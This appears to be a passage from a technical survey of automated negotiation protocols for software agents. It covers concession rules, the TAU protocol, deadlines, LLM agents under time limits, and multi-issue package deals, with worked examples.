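| Asks for any price above its current limit | no | $7.10 | 80.4% |
| Raises its price only when its limit forces it to | yes | $10.05 | 97.9% |
| Also raises its price at random, one time in ten | yes | $10.11 | 93.3% |

The first seller avoids getting stuck by never going below the highest value its limit will reach, so it misses many early deals. The second makes some of those deals but often gets stuck. A seller that can raise its price avoids both problems. The random increases in the last row were meant to hurry buyers who accept when they expect the next offer to be worse. They added very little surplus and reduced the agreement rate by almost five percentage points.

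A second experiment, with 720,000 trials, added agents that reacted to each other, for example by copying the opponent's last move. Average surplus rose from 8.37 under the stricter rule to 9.62 under the freer one, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal rose from 65% to 100%. If failures again counted as zero, the average successful deal was worth about 12.9 under the stricter rule and 9.6 under the freer one. The freer rule therefore raised average surplus by producing deals in negotiations that would otherwise have failed, and those extra deals were probably small.

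The design favoured the freer rule. Every limit moved in the direction that traps a seller, and a trapped agent could not restart the talks, because the experimenters assumed that reopening them was very costly. Both limits reached $100 by the end, so a deal was always possible for agents that stayed in the talks long enough. Winoto and colleagues left falling limits, and limits that move in opposite directions, for later work.

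They also name three kinds of agent that could reverse the result. Some agents may raise and lower their offers arbitrarily, which the stricter rule prevents. Others may take a withdrawn concession as a sign of bad faith and leave the negotiation. And an agent under little time pressure may use withdrawals to threaten or mislead its opponent. The simulations did not include deliberately hostile agents, so they can't show how much damage such agents would do.

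On this evidence, a designer should let agents withdraw concessions when values change quickly during negotiation and restarting would be a serious setback, as in the sale of a forecast that becomes useless when the stock market closes. Banning withdrawal is better when values are stable, since an honest agent then has little need to backtrack, or when the designer doesn't trust the agents.

### TAU

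In Mohammad's protocol TAU (Tentative Agreements Unique Offers), agents can take turns or make their offers in parallel. An agent may hold out by repeating its last offer, but it must then keep repeating that offer for the rest of the negotiation. The TAU code in NegMAS breaks off the negotiation if an agent returns to any older offer or if all the agents are repeating their offers.

TAU also changes what counts as agreement. An agent that receives an offer can select it to mark it as acceptable. An outcome becomes the agreement only when every agent has both offered and selected it. Checking this requires keeping a full history of offers and selections. But an agent can safely propose an outcome it does not want, because the proposal cannot bind it unless it later selects that outcome.

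Mohammad pairs the protocol with a strategy called WAR, for Wasting Accepting Rational. A WAR agent first offers every outcome that is worse for it than no deal, in random order. It then offers the remaining outcomes from best to worst and repeats the last one when it runs out. It selects any offer that is at least as good as no deal.

The table shows two WAR agents negotiating in parallel over the sale of a pump, with only five possible deals: €1,200, €1,300 or €1,400 with delivery in one week, and €1,200 or €1,400 with delivery in two weeks.

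| Round | Buyer's offer | Seller selects it | Seller's offer | Buyer selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,400, 2 weeks | yes | €1,400, 2 weeks | no |
| 2 | €1,200, 1 week | yes | €1,400, 1 week | yes |
| 3 | €1,300, 1 week | yes | €1,300, 1 week | yes |

In round 1 both agents offer the same outcome, but it is a wasted offer for the buyer because it is worth only 0.3 to them, while renting is worth 0.5. The buyer doesn't select it, so the agents don't reach an agreement. In round 3 both agents offer and select €1,300 with delivery in one week.

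The wasted offers affect how the agents divide the gains. Suppose another customer again offers the seller a deal worth 0.75. The seller now has to offer three unacceptable outcomes first, so it makes its first serious offer in round 4. By then the buyer has conceded as far as €1,400 for one week. The seller offers the same terms in round 5 and they agree. Two MiCRO agents missed this deal, but WAR agents cannot, because each eventually offers every outcome and selects every acceptable one.

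More generally, an agent with a good alternative wastes more offers and so has to concede less. If each agent scores an outcome by how many places it ranks above the worst one that agent would accept, the agents end at the outcome whose lower score is highest. In the table, €1,300 for one week scores two for both agents. Mohammad describes this result as fair under an ordinal version of the economist Ehud Kalai's bargaining solution, which equalises the agents' gains. Like MiCRO, it does not depend on how much utility each place is worth.

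### How far the guarantees go

Mohammad states that TAU with WAR always reaches an agreement when a mutually beneficial one exists, and that the agreement is Pareto optimal and fair in this ordinal sense. The result applies to two agents with a finite list of outcomes and no information about each other's preferences. It also requires that if another outcome gives one agent exactly the same utility as the final agreement, it does so for the other agent too.

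The five-outcome example meets this last condition, but the full pump sale does not. In the full sale, the buyer values €1,300 in one week and €1,000 in two weeks equally, while the seller much prefers the first. Depending on how the agents order tied offers, they could settle on either €1,200 or €1,300 with delivery in one week. Both outcomes are Pareto optimal, but the theorem does not determine which one the agents reach.

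Mohammad also reports that TAU with WAR is fairer and faster in practice than leading strategies for alternating offers, but gives no figures. The gain in speed is plausible against agents that hold out until a deadline, but TAU with WAR will not always be faster. In the full pump sale, two WAR agents would need 11 or 12 rounds, while the MiCRO agents needed six. The number of rounds can grow with the number of outcomes, so in a space of ten million outcomes, an agent that finds half of them unacceptable would begin with five million wasted offers.

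Mohammad names only one disadvantage, that the agents reveal more information. A WAR agent immediately selects every acceptable offer, so the other side learns from each reply whether that outcome beats the agent's reservation value. Under alternating offers, a buyer can refuse €1,400 early on without revealing whether it would eventually pay that much.

This could matter during the negotiation as well as afterwards. In the table, the buyer selects €1,400 for one week in round 2. A seller that sees this, and knows the buyer is using WAR, can repeat that offer from round 3 onwards. The buyer will reach the same outcome on its own list in round 4, and the seller will get 0.8 instead of 0.6. Mohammad calls WAR a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is its best choice at every point given what it believes about the other. But in Mohammad's formal model, an agent chooses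 its offers from the outcomes the rules still allow, without using the other side's earlier selections. A real agent could easily record those selections, so a designer relying on the equilibrium would have to hide them until the negotiation ends.

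## Deadlines and the cost of delay

Most negotiating software works to a deadline. *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) points out that without one, a negotiation might go on forever, especially if the agents lose nothing by delaying. A deadline also changes the balance of power. In Rubinstein's unlimited negotiation, neither agent can make a final offer because another round always follows. When the rules allow only a fixed number of offers, both agents know which of them has the right to make the last one.

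### Working backwards from the last offer

Suppose a buyer and a seller again divide the €400 between their price limits, know each other's limits and lose 10% of the deal's value with each round of delay (d = 0.9). The rules allow n offers in total, starting with the buyer's, and both agents get nothing if no offer succeeds. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, solve this game by starting from the last round, a method they adapt from the economist Ingolf Ståhl:

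1. With one offer, the buyer asks for all €400. The seller gets nothing whether or not it accepts, and the model assumes that it does.
2. With two offers, the seller could refuse the first and take everything in round 2, which is worth 90% of the money now. The buyer has to offer that much and keeps 10%.
3. With three offers, the buyer has the last word. A seller that refuses the first offer could keep only 10% in round 2, worth 9% now, so the buyer offers 9% and keeps 91%.
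4. With four offers, a seller that refuses could keep 91% in round 2, worth 81.9% now. The buyer keeps 18.1%.

Each share equals 1 minus d times the share for a deadline one round shorter. With n offers, the first proposer therefore gets

1 − d + d² − … + (−d)^(n−1) = (1 − (−d)^n) / (1 + d)

The agents settle on the first offer for any n, but the price depends heavily on who would have made the last offer.

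| Offers allowed | Who would make the last offer | Buyer's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buyer | 100% | €1,000 |
| 2 | seller | 10% | €1,360 |
| 3 | buyer | 91% | €1,036 |
| 4 | seller | 18.1% | €1,328 |
| 10 | seller | 34.3% | €1,263 |
| 11 | buyer | 69.1% | €1,123 |
| 20 | seller | 46.2% | €1,215 |
| 21 | buyer | 58.4% | €1,166 |
| 50 | seller | 52.4% | €1,191 |
| no limit | nobody | 52.6% | €1,189 |

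As n grows, (−d)^n shrinks towards zero and the share approaches 1/(1 + d), which is Rubinstein's result. How close it gets depends on d^n, the fraction of the deal's value that would be left at the deadline. Suppose the deal loses half its value in a day and the deadline is a day away. Even if the agents can exchange a thousand offers in that time, the buyer gets about 25% when the seller has the last offer and about 75% when the buyer has it, a difference of €200 in the price. Fast messages therefore make the advantage of moving first negligible without reducing the advantage of moving last. If the deal loses no value before the deadline, the agent with the last offer takes everything, however many rounds come before it.

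An operator can soften this by tossing a coin for the right to make the final offer, as long as the toss happens only when the final round arrives. Each agent then expects half of what is left by then. With d = 0.9, the agent who proposes one round earlier keeps 55%.

Real opponents only partly follow the theory. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aglan, 2026) describes a rule-based agent that used this calculation in GLEE, a competition whose entrants bargain with people, language models and the organisers' own programs. The organisers ranked each payoff against those of other players in the same role and setting. An early version of the agent opened by asking for less than half whenever the opponent would have the last offer. Srivastava and Aglan call this their largest design error, because most players settled near an even split anyway.

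They later replayed thousands of logged games with different strategies. When the log determined all of the opponent's replies, pure equilibrium play ranked 5 to 8 percentile points below their final strategy. Across all replays, many of which needed a statistical model to guess the opponent's replies, it ranked about 25 points below. Insisting on even splits also did worse than the final strategy.

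In GLEE's price negotiations, where the product keeps its value from round to round, the same agent profited greatly from the deadline. One round before the limit, it made a counter-offer that left the opponent almost nothing. Opponents accepted 670 of 738 such offers, and the agent kept a median of 99% of the money at stake. Srivastava and Aglan had switched this tactic on only after it worked ten times out of ten. Many of the opponents were also programs, whereas people often turn down lopsided offers even when refusing costs them money.

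### When each agent hides its deadline

The calculation changes when the agents have separate, secret deadlines. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) let two agents bargain over how to divide a sum of money, making and accepting offers at any moment and in any order. They proved that the only equilibrium outcome is for both to wait until the first deadline, when the agent facing it concedes everything to the other.

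A simple case shows why an early offer fails. Suppose each agent's deadline is equally likely to be any whole number of hours away, from one to ten. If both wait, the agent with the later deadline gets the €400, and in a tie each gets €200 on average. Now suppose agents can avoid the wait by proposing an even split.

An agent with six hours or more has a better than even chance of outlasting its opponent, so it won't make this proposal. The recipient can therefore infer that the sender has at most five hours. A recipient that also has five hours expects €360 from waiting, so it refuses. Only agents with four hours or less would then settle, but a recipient with four hours can infer this and expects €350 from waiting, so it refuses too. The same reasoning repeats until only agents with one hour left would share the money. Acceptance would also show the sender that its opponent was short of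 time and would soon have conceded more.

When deadlines are secret, an agent that runs out of time can't persuade the other by warning that both will lose the deal, because any agent could claim to be out of time. If an agent can prove its deadline, disclosing it may help, because the deadline then puts pressure on both sides. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) cites research in which negotiators expected to lose by revealing their deadlines, although the theory predicted otherwise.

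The result requires firm deadlines, after which a deal is worth nothing to the agent concerned. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings point out in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information* that it also assumes both agents know how much money there is to divide and how likely each deadline is. If they were unsure whether any deal was possible, an early offer could reveal useful information about price limits as well as weakness. Sandholm and Vulkan found that in most cases an agent's payoff does not depend on its impatience, measured by its discount factor, or on its attitude to risk.

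They also give a protocol that produces the same outcome but makes it easy for agents to choose a strategy. In one version, each agent reports its deadline, and when the earlier deadline arrives, the agent with the later one receives everything. An agent that understates its deadline risks losing money it could have had, while one that overstates it can only win extra deals that come too late to be useful. Reporting the true deadline is therefore the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and the agents no longer have to exchange offers. They still have to wait, because otherwise every agent would report a very late deadline.

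Fatima and colleagues reached a partly different result with alternating offers. In their model, each agent privately holds an estimate of the other's deadline and price limit, and changes its offers along a curve like those of the Boulware and conceder agents. The agent with the later deadline still gets the whole price surplus, but the cost of delay now affects the agents' payoffs. In one simulation, the buyer preferred a late agreement and the seller had two possible deadlines. Gambling on the later deadline was worthwhile only if the chance of the earlier one was below about 30%. That threshold rose when the two deadlines were further apart, because the buyer had more to gain by waiting.

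### Taking turns with one uncertain deadline

When agents take turns and delay is costly, an agent with an early deadline can do better than in Sandholm and Vulkan's waiting game. In a version of the €400 example with d = 0.9, the buyer moves first. The buyer's deadline is equally likely to be round 2 or round 3, and only the buyer knows which. The seller can stay for all three rounds.

If the seller knew that the deadline was round 2, it would have the last offer, and the buyer would have to give it €360 at once. If the seller knew that the deadline was round 3, it would accept €36. A buyer with the early deadline would therefore like to offer €36 and be taken for one with the later deadline. But if every buyer with the early deadline did this, the seller would refuse and demand everything in round 2, when half of all buyers would have to accept. If none of them did, the seller would accept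 every offer of €36, and a buyer with the early deadline would gain by bluffing.

Neither fixed choice is stable, so both agents have to randomise. The hurried buyer bluffs by offering €36 one time in nine and otherwise offers €360. An offer of €36 then has a 10% chance of coming from a hurried buyer, just enough to make the seller indifferent between accepting and refusing. The seller accepts it about 11% of the time, which makes the hurried buyer indifferent between the two offers. About half of these negotiations continue past the first round. Most hurried buyers, however, offer €360 immediately and still keep €40, because the seller would lose that much by waiting.

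Gatti, Di Giunta and Marino (2008), in *Alternating-Offers Bargaining with One-Sided Uncertain Deadlines*, show how to find such an equilibrium in general when only the buyer's deadline is uncertain. At each point in the negotiation, the agent either takes a single action or chooses among several with calculated probabilities. Their algorithm works backwards from the last possible deadline. With linear utilities, its running time is proportional to the length of the negotiation times the number of issues, and in long negotiations the number of possible deadlines barely affects it.

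The calculation becomes much harder if the seller is also uncertain about the buyer's price limit and discount factor. Ceppi, Gatti and Iuliano (2011), in *Solving Strategic Bargaining with Arbitrary One–Sided Uncertainty*, treat each combination of limit, discount factor and deadline as a possible type of buyer. With two types, their program solved a negotiation of 500 rounds in about three minutes. With three types, 14 rounds took 52 minutes, and with six types the program couldn't finish eight rounds in an hour. Because the running time grows exponentially with the deadline, faster computers add only a few rounds. An operator that publishes a common deadline removes one of the unknowns. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings found that when parties negotiate several issues under uncertain deadlines, each does best to settle all the issues as a package.

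### Why deals bunch at the deadline

The models with known deadlines and preferences predict immediate agreement, but people tend to settle late, a pattern economists call the deadline effect. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* summarises experiments in which most agreements came in the final seconds, and full information did little to speed them up.

Private valuations can cause a last-minute burst of trade even when the deadline is public. *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (Fuchs and Skrzypacz, 2013) studies a seller that makes all the offers to a buyer whose valuation it doesn't know. As offers become more frequent, some trade takes place gradually before the deadline, followed by a burst at the deadline.

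A two-round example shows the pattern. Suppose the seller's limit is €1,000, the buyer's is equally likely to be anywhere from €1,000 to €1,400, and d is 0.9. The seller's best prices are about €1,186 in the first round and €1,169 in the second. About 15% of buyers accept the first price, 42% accept the second, and the rest never buy. The first price can't be much higher because buyers know a lower one will follow.

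Fuchs and Skrzypacz also found that more time does not always make the outcome more efficient. Suppose now that 80% of buyers would pay €1,400 and the rest €1,100. If the seller can make only one offer, it asks for €1,400, and the average combined gain is €320. With a second round, if all the high-value buyers bought in the first, the seller would then cut the price to €1,100, so they would have done better to wait. In equilibrium, one in twelve of them waits, which leaves enough of them in the market for the seller to keep its price at €1,400. The low-value buyers still don't buy, and because some sales happen a round late, the average gain falls to about €317.

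Hurkens and Vulkan (2006), in *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining*, review several other explanations, two of which depend directly on the protocol. In a model by Ma and Manove, messages take a random time to arrive. Agents hold back their offers at first, most deals come near the deadline, and some offers arrive too late. In a model by Fershtman and Seidmann, an agent that has rejected an offer may not later accept a worse one, and agreement comes only at the deadline. A designer might adopt such a rule to discourage agents from rejecting reasonable offers, but it could delay agreement.

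A random deadline may lead agents to settle earlier, but it is unlikely to help much where they can gain by looking stubborn. Hurkens and Vulkan cite a model by Yildiz in which agents settle late under a fixed deadline but immediately under a random one. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, however, finds a deadline effect even when agents are uncertain when time will run out. In that model, some agents are truly obstinate, and rational ones imitate them, risking the deal in the hope that the other side will give way first.

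In a market, differences between deadlines can cause delay even if everyone knows them. Hurkens and Vulkan model traders who meet in random pairs, with one of each pair chosen at random to make an offer, and return to the market if they disagree. Suppose that each day almost everyone in the market has to trade that day. A trader who can wait one more day gets the whole surplus when it makes the offer and otherwise insists on the half it could expect tomorrow, so it averages about three quarters. Two traders who can each wait two more days therefore both expect about three quarters tomorrow, and if they meet today they can't agree on a split. Hurkens and Vulkan show that an operator can eliminate the delay by pairing traders who have the same deadline. Traders with long deadlines then earn less, but if all traders can choose where to trade, those with long deadlines follow those with short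 ones into the operator's market.

### Rounds or the clock

A limit on rounds gives every agent the same number of chances to make an offer, however slowly it computes. It suits protocols in which the agents move simultaneously, such as monotonic concession and the parallel version of TAU, because neither agent moves last. Under alternating offers, it has the drawback shown above: one agent knows it will make the final offer. A round limit also does not guarantee that the negotiation ends by a particular time, since an agent can delay its reply. GLEE's organisers dealt with this by giving each player 120 seconds per turn.

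A clock limit guarantees an end time but makes the last offer harder to predict. Clock limits are common in tests of software agents. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020), for example, allows 60 seconds for each negotiation in GENIUS and rescales that time to run from 0 to 1. A strategy that concedes according to the fraction of time used can run under either kind of limit.

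A deadline can favour faster agents, though. *A Continuous Model of Multilateral Bargaining with Random Arrival Times* analyses a negotiation with a deadline in which chances to make an offer arrive at random. When all players must agree, each player's expected share is proportional to how often its chances arrive, so an agent that gets chances twice as often as its only opponent can expect two thirds. The model takes these rates as given, but a faster program or a better network connection could plausibly give an agent more chances.

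Time limits also favour protocols with short, simple rounds. Two agents exchanging single offers can fit many rounds into a minute, while a protocol that collects an offer from everyone and holds a vote on each one completes fewer. This difference matters when interpreting the three-minute tests of the multiparty protocols SAOP and AMOP. A time limit would also be a serious problem for TAU in a large outcome space. An agent using the WAR strategy that has to begin with five million wasted offers would need more than 80 minutes to make them, even at a thousand rounds per second.

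Language models have had particular trouble with time limits. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute. Agents told the limit only at the start reached agreement in 12 of 300 negotiations. When they were also told the remaining time at every turn, they agreed in 97 of 300. When the limit was five to nine messages instead, they agreed in 98% to 100%.

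The negotiations against the clock averaged about seven messages, so lack of opportunity does not explain the difference. Offers were about equally good whether or not the agents saw the remaining time, but agents that saw it accepted them much more often. In follow-up tests with three models, telling agents in words that time was short sometimes worked better than a numerical countdown. Asking them to track the time themselves helped some models and hurt others. Newer models may manage better, but an operator using agents like these would be safer with a limit on messages than a limit on time.

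Losing track of time can also be an advantage if the other side knows about it. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) analyses bargaining with a responder that forgets how many rounds have passed. In one equilibrium, the proposer keeps making the offer it prefers, and the responder sometimes refuses because a better one may come later. The responder may refuse even in the final round, since it cannot tell that no more offers will follow. The proposer knows this, so it may concede at the deadline to save the deal.

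## Settling several issues together, in parallel or in sequence

In the pump sale, every offer named both a price and a delivery date. The protocol could instead have made the agents settle the two separately. If they then met halfway on each, they would agree on €1,200 and two weeks, although both would prefer €1,300 and one week. The buyer can propose paying €100 more for the earlier date only in an offer that covers both issues.

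Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *On Efficient Procedures for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, compared three ways of handling several issues:

- In the package deal, every offer covers all the issues, and the other agent accepts or rejects it as a whole.
- In the simultaneous procedure, the agents divide the issues into groups and negotiate all the groups at the same time but independently. A group can contain one issue or several, and an offer covers everything in its group.
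- In the sequential procedure, the agents negotiate the groups one after another. Each agreement takes effect at once, and talks on the next group start in the following round.

### The cheapest acceptable package

In their model, two agents make alternating offers up to a known deadline. They can divide each issue in any proportion, and an agent's utility is the sum of its shares, each multiplied by a weight for that issue. As with a single issue, the agents reason backwards from the last round, when the proposer takes everything. In any earlier round, the proposer has to give the responder its continuation value, the utility the responder would get by refusing and making the next offer.

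When there is one issue, only one split gives the responder exactly this much, but when there are several, many packages do, and the proposer looks for the one it values most. This is a version of the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with the most valuable mix of goods and may take any fraction of each. The solution is to pack the goods with the highest value per kilogram first.

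The proposer starts with an offer that keeps everything for itself. For each issue, it divides its own weight by the responder's to find how much utility it loses for every unit the responder gains. It gives away the issue with the lowest ratio first, then the next lowest, and stops when the offer gives the responder its continuation value.

Fatima and colleagues give an example with three issues, which could be a day's use of each of three machines that laboratories A and B share. A values a full day on machines 1, 2 and 3 at 1, 2 and 3 respectively. B values them at 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A makes the first offer, B can make the second and last, and the value halves between the two rounds (d = 0.5).

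1. If B refuses A's offer, it takes everything in round 2, which is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.875 to it. A therefore has to offer B 0.875.
2. Each unit of utility for B costs A 1 unit on machine 1, 4 on machine 2 and 12 on machine 3.
3. A gives B seven eighths of the day on machine 1 and keeps everything else, which is worth 1/8 + 2 + 3 = 5.125.

| How the laboratories negotiate | A's utility | B's utility |
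|---|---|---|
| All three machines as a package | 5.125 | 0.875 |
| Machines 1 and 2 together, machine 3 in parallel | 3.75 | 0.875 |
| Each machine separately, in parallel | 3 | 0.875 |
| Machines 1 and 2 first, then machine 3, with two rounds for each | 3 | 0.8125 |

When machine 3 is negotiated separately, A has to give up half of it, which is worth 1.5 to A but only 0.125 to B. A would have lost far less by compensating B with time on machine 1. B gets the same in the first three rows because, with only two rounds, its continuation value is half of everything however the issues are grouped. A therefore gets all the gains from trading between issues.

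### How the procedures compare

The table gives Fatima and colleagues' results for known deadlines. In it, m is the number of issues, M is the number of issues in the largest group, and n is the number of rounds.

| | Package deal | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal? | yes | not always | not always |
| When the agents agree | round 1 | round 1 | one group per round |
| Only one equilibrium division? | if every issue has a different ratio of weights | if this holds within each group | if this holds within each group |
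| Computing time grows with | m × n | M × n | M × n |

Ties between ratios do little harm when the agents know each other's weights. Suppose A values two machines at 1 and 2, and B values them at 2 and 4, again with two rounds and d = 0.5. A can give B three quarters of machine 2, or all of machine 1 and a quarter of machine 2. Either way, A gets 1.5 and B gets 3.

The shorter computing time, M × n, applies only if an agent works on all the groups in parallel, because it includes only the largest group. The total work is still proportional to m × n, because the groups together contain all the issues.

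### Do both agents gain from a package?

Fatima and colleagues conclude that the package deal is best for both agents, however the other procedures group the issues. They argue that it is at least as good as the simultaneous procedure because it allows trades across all the issues, not just within groups. They also argue that the simultaneous procedure is better than the sequential one because agents that settle a group later have less left to divide.

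The first argument is incomplete. For a given continuation value, the proposer can't lose by having more trades to choose from. But packages also change the continuation values, because both agents expect to make better trades in later rounds too. This change can leave the responder worse off.

Suppose A now values the machines at 4, 1 and 3, and B values them at 1, 4 and 1. There are four rounds, A goes first, and d is still 0.5.

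| How the laboratories negotiate | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| All three machines as a package | 7.363 | 2.547 |
| Machines 1 and 2 together, machine 3 in parallel | 6.318 | 2.602 |
| Each machine separately, in parallel | 5 | 2.25 |

B does slightly better when machine 3 is kept out of the package. A would be the proposer in round 3, and could expect 1.813 from that round with the full package, compared with 1.469 if machine 3 were separate. B's offer in round 2 would have to match what A could expect in round 3. The full package lets B provide this value at less loss to itself, by giving A time on machine 1, but B has to provide so much more that it is worse off overall. Because B would get less in round 2, A can offer it less in round 1.

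The proposer can also do worse with a package. If B made the first offer and the negotiation had only three rounds, B would get 5.094 from the package and 5.203 with machine 3 settled separately.

These losses are only about 2%, and in the four-round example the package raises the laboratories' combined utility by 11%. If all the issues lose value at the same rate, neither agent gets less from the full package than from settling every issue separately in parallel. A designer who wants an efficient outcome therefore still has good reason to choose packages, but an agent that can influence the grouping may prefer to keep some issues out of the package.

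### The order of the issues

The second argument, that later agreements are worse for both agents, holds if each group has its own limit on rounds, but it can fail if one deadline covers all the talks, because starting later can change who makes the last offer.

Suppose two agents have to divide two sums, €300 and €100. The money loses 10% of its value after the first round, all talks must end by round 2, and the same agent opens the talks on each sum.

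| Order | Opening agent gets | Other agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both sums at once | €40 | €360 |
| €300 first, then €100 | €120 | €270 |
| €100 first, then €300 | €280 | €90 |

The opening agent keeps only 10% of a sum settled in round 1, as in the earlier price negotiation with two offers. It gets all of any sum left for round 2, because the other agent has no time to make a counter-offer. The opening agent therefore prefers to settle the sums in sequence, with the larger one last, even though delay destroys some of the money. The other agent prefers to settle both at once.

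The agenda is the order in which agents take up the issues. A protocol can fix it beforehand or let the agents decide what to discuss next. *An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2004) describes the second option as more flexible.

In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, Fatima and colleagues review economists' earlier work on agendas in negotiations without deadlines. Inderst found that the package deal was best when the agents had complete information. Bac and Raff showed that the sequential procedure can be best when one agent is unsure how patient the other is. In a model by Busch and Horstmann, the agents first bargain over the agenda, and they may want different ones.

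When agents settle issues at different times, they also have to decide whether to carry out each agreement immediately or wait until they have settled everything. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings found in *Multi-issue negotiation under time constraints* (2002) that carrying out the agreements one by one gave a better outcome. Their 2004 paper identifies conditions under which the agents disagree about which option is better.

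### Packages under uncertain deadlines

Fatima and colleagues also analyse agents that know their own deadlines but not each other's. Each agent's deadline is one of r possible rounds, and both agents know how likely each round is. For each type of opponent, the proposer works out which package concedes the least but would still be accepted. It then calculates its expected utility from offering each of these packages and chooses the best.

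An agent's best offer may be one that risks ending without a deal. In one of their examples, the agents have two issues, which A values at 1 and 2 and B at 2 and 1, and d is again 0.5. A has to leave after round 1 and believes there is a 90% chance that B does too. If B can stay until round 2, it expects 1.35 from waiting, because it thinks A will probably still be there. A could offer B this much, be sure of a deal and keep 2.325. But if A asks for everything, it has a 90% chance of getting 3, for an average of 2.7. It therefore asks for everything and accepts a 10% chance of no deal.

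If an offer fails and both agents still have time, the proposer rules out the type of opponent the offer was aimed at. With three possible deadlines, an agent that proposes in rounds 1 and 3 and is refused both times has only one type left to consider in round 5. With r possible deadlines, the agents agree by round 2r − 1 unless one runs out of time first. This reasoning assumes that an opponent's reply reveals its type. In the earlier example with one uncertain deadline, a hurried buyer sometimes imitated a patient one, so its behaviour was a less reliable sign of its deadline.

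The comparison between the procedures stays largely the same. The package deal and the simultaneous procedure can still produce agreement in the first round, while the sequential procedure needs at least one round per group. Fatima and colleagues still class only the package deal as Pareto optimal, but this can apply only to the offers, since a failed negotiation wastes everything. Their extended argument that packages are best for both agents has the same gaps as before.

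Computing time rises quickly with the number of possible deadlines, r. For the package deal, it is proportional to m × r³ × T × (N − T/2), where N is the latest possible deadline and T is the largest number of rounds the agents might need. If N is 20, going from two possible deadlines to four multiplies computing time by about 17.

### Issues that agents cannot divide or value separately

The greedy method gives an exact answer because the agents can divide every issue and their utilities are weighted sums. Many real issues don't meet these conditions. For example, a contract may have to go to one firm or the other.

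Suppose each machine must go to one laboratory for the whole day. A values the machines at 1, 4 and 4, B values them at 2, 5 and 3, and there are two rounds with d = 0.5. B could get 5 by waiting, so A has to offer B at least 5. The greedy method gives away machine 1 and then machine 2, so A loses 5. A could have given B only machine 2, which B values at 5, and lost 4.

Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2007), in *Approximate and Online Multi-Issue Negotiation*, show that finding the equilibrium offers for indivisible issues is NP-hard, even with complete information. Exact methods for such problems can take exponentially longer as the number of issues grows. An agent can easily check all 1,024 ways of allocating ten issues, but with 40 issues there are about a trillion. The paper therefore proposes strategies that approximate the equilibrium but run much faster.

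In one version of their model, Fatima and colleagues make issues interdependent by letting the value of an agent's share of one issue depend on how much larger or smaller it is than the agent's other shares. Adding up the agent's utilities merges these effects into a new set of weights, so the greedy method still works. But some of the new weights can be negative, meaning the agent would rather have none of those issues. The published strategy still has the last proposer take everything, so it needs correcting in those cases.

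The formula can't represent a buyer who wants a chair only if it comes with a matching table. Preferences like this make utility nonlinear, and the proposer may have to settle for an approximate solution. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that the package deal may then not be Pareto optimal. In a later paper, *An analysis of feasible solutions for multi-issue negotiation involving non-linear utility functions*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings examine two ways to reduce the computation. The agents can replace their utility functions with linear approximations and negotiate a package, or keep the original functions and negotiate the issues in parallel.

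### Sending several packages at once

An agent that doesn't know the other's priorities can't calculate the package that concedes the least while still being acceptable to the other, but it can offer several packages to choose from. *A Decentralized Model for Automated Multi-attribute Negotiations with Incomplete Information* (Lai, Sycara and Li, 2008) uses this idea in a protocol now known as k-alternating offers. On its turn, an agent accepts one of the offers it has just received, leaves the negotiation, or sends up to k different offers of its own. If k is 1, this is the ordinary alternating offers protocol.

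Suppose the pump buyer is aiming for a utility of 0.6. Both €1,400 with one week and €1,100 with two weeks give it that utility, but the first is worth 0.8 to the seller and the second only 0.3. If the buyer can send only one offer, it may send the second, be refused and concede more than it needed to. With k = 2, it can send both and let the seller choose.

With many issues, an agent may have thousands of equally good packages to choose from. In Lai and colleagues' method, the agent takes the best offer it has received and finds the closest package that meets its own target. It proposes that package along with others picked at random from similar ones. In their experiments, agents with complex preferences and incomplete information reached nearly Pareto-optimal agreements without a mediator.

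*Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (Sánchez-Anguix, Valero and colleagues, 2016) tested k at 1, 3, 5 and 7 in randomly generated negotiations. Each negotiation had six issues with ten possible values each, giving a million possible outcomes, and the agents' preferences depended on combinations of values. One strategy could search all the outcomes, and a second used a sample drawn before the talks. A third used a sample and also created new packages during the talks by combining parts of its own and its opponent's offers. With all three strategies, a higher k brought agreements closer to the Pareto-optimal outcomes and the Nash solution, and reduced the number of rounds.

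Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues suggest that fewer rounds could save bandwidth, but they did not count the offers sent. In their results for the mixing strategy, an agent examined 773 packages on average with k = 1 and 3,357 with k = 7. By their formula for this number, the talks took about 5 rounds with k = 1 and 4.3 with k = 7. If agents always sent as many offers as they could, each sent about 5 with k = 1 and 30 with k = 7. A higher k therefore saves a little time if all the offers in a round fit into one message, but agents have to send and process far more data.

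The importance of message size depends on the devices. In a test with k = 3 and five issues, a phone and a PC completed a negotiation in 0.77 seconds on average, and sending and waiting for offers took more than half of that. Larger messages would matter little here, but they could matter to an agent negotiating with hundreds of others over a slow connection.

Offers that are equally good for the sender reveal how the sender trades one issue against another. A seller that receives the buyer's two offers for the pump, and guesses that they are equally good for the buyer, learns that the buyer would pay €300 more to have the pump a week earlier. The tests don't show what a more aggressive opponent could do with this extra information, because they paired agents that conceded at the same steady rate and had the same deadline.

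## What agents believe about each other's values

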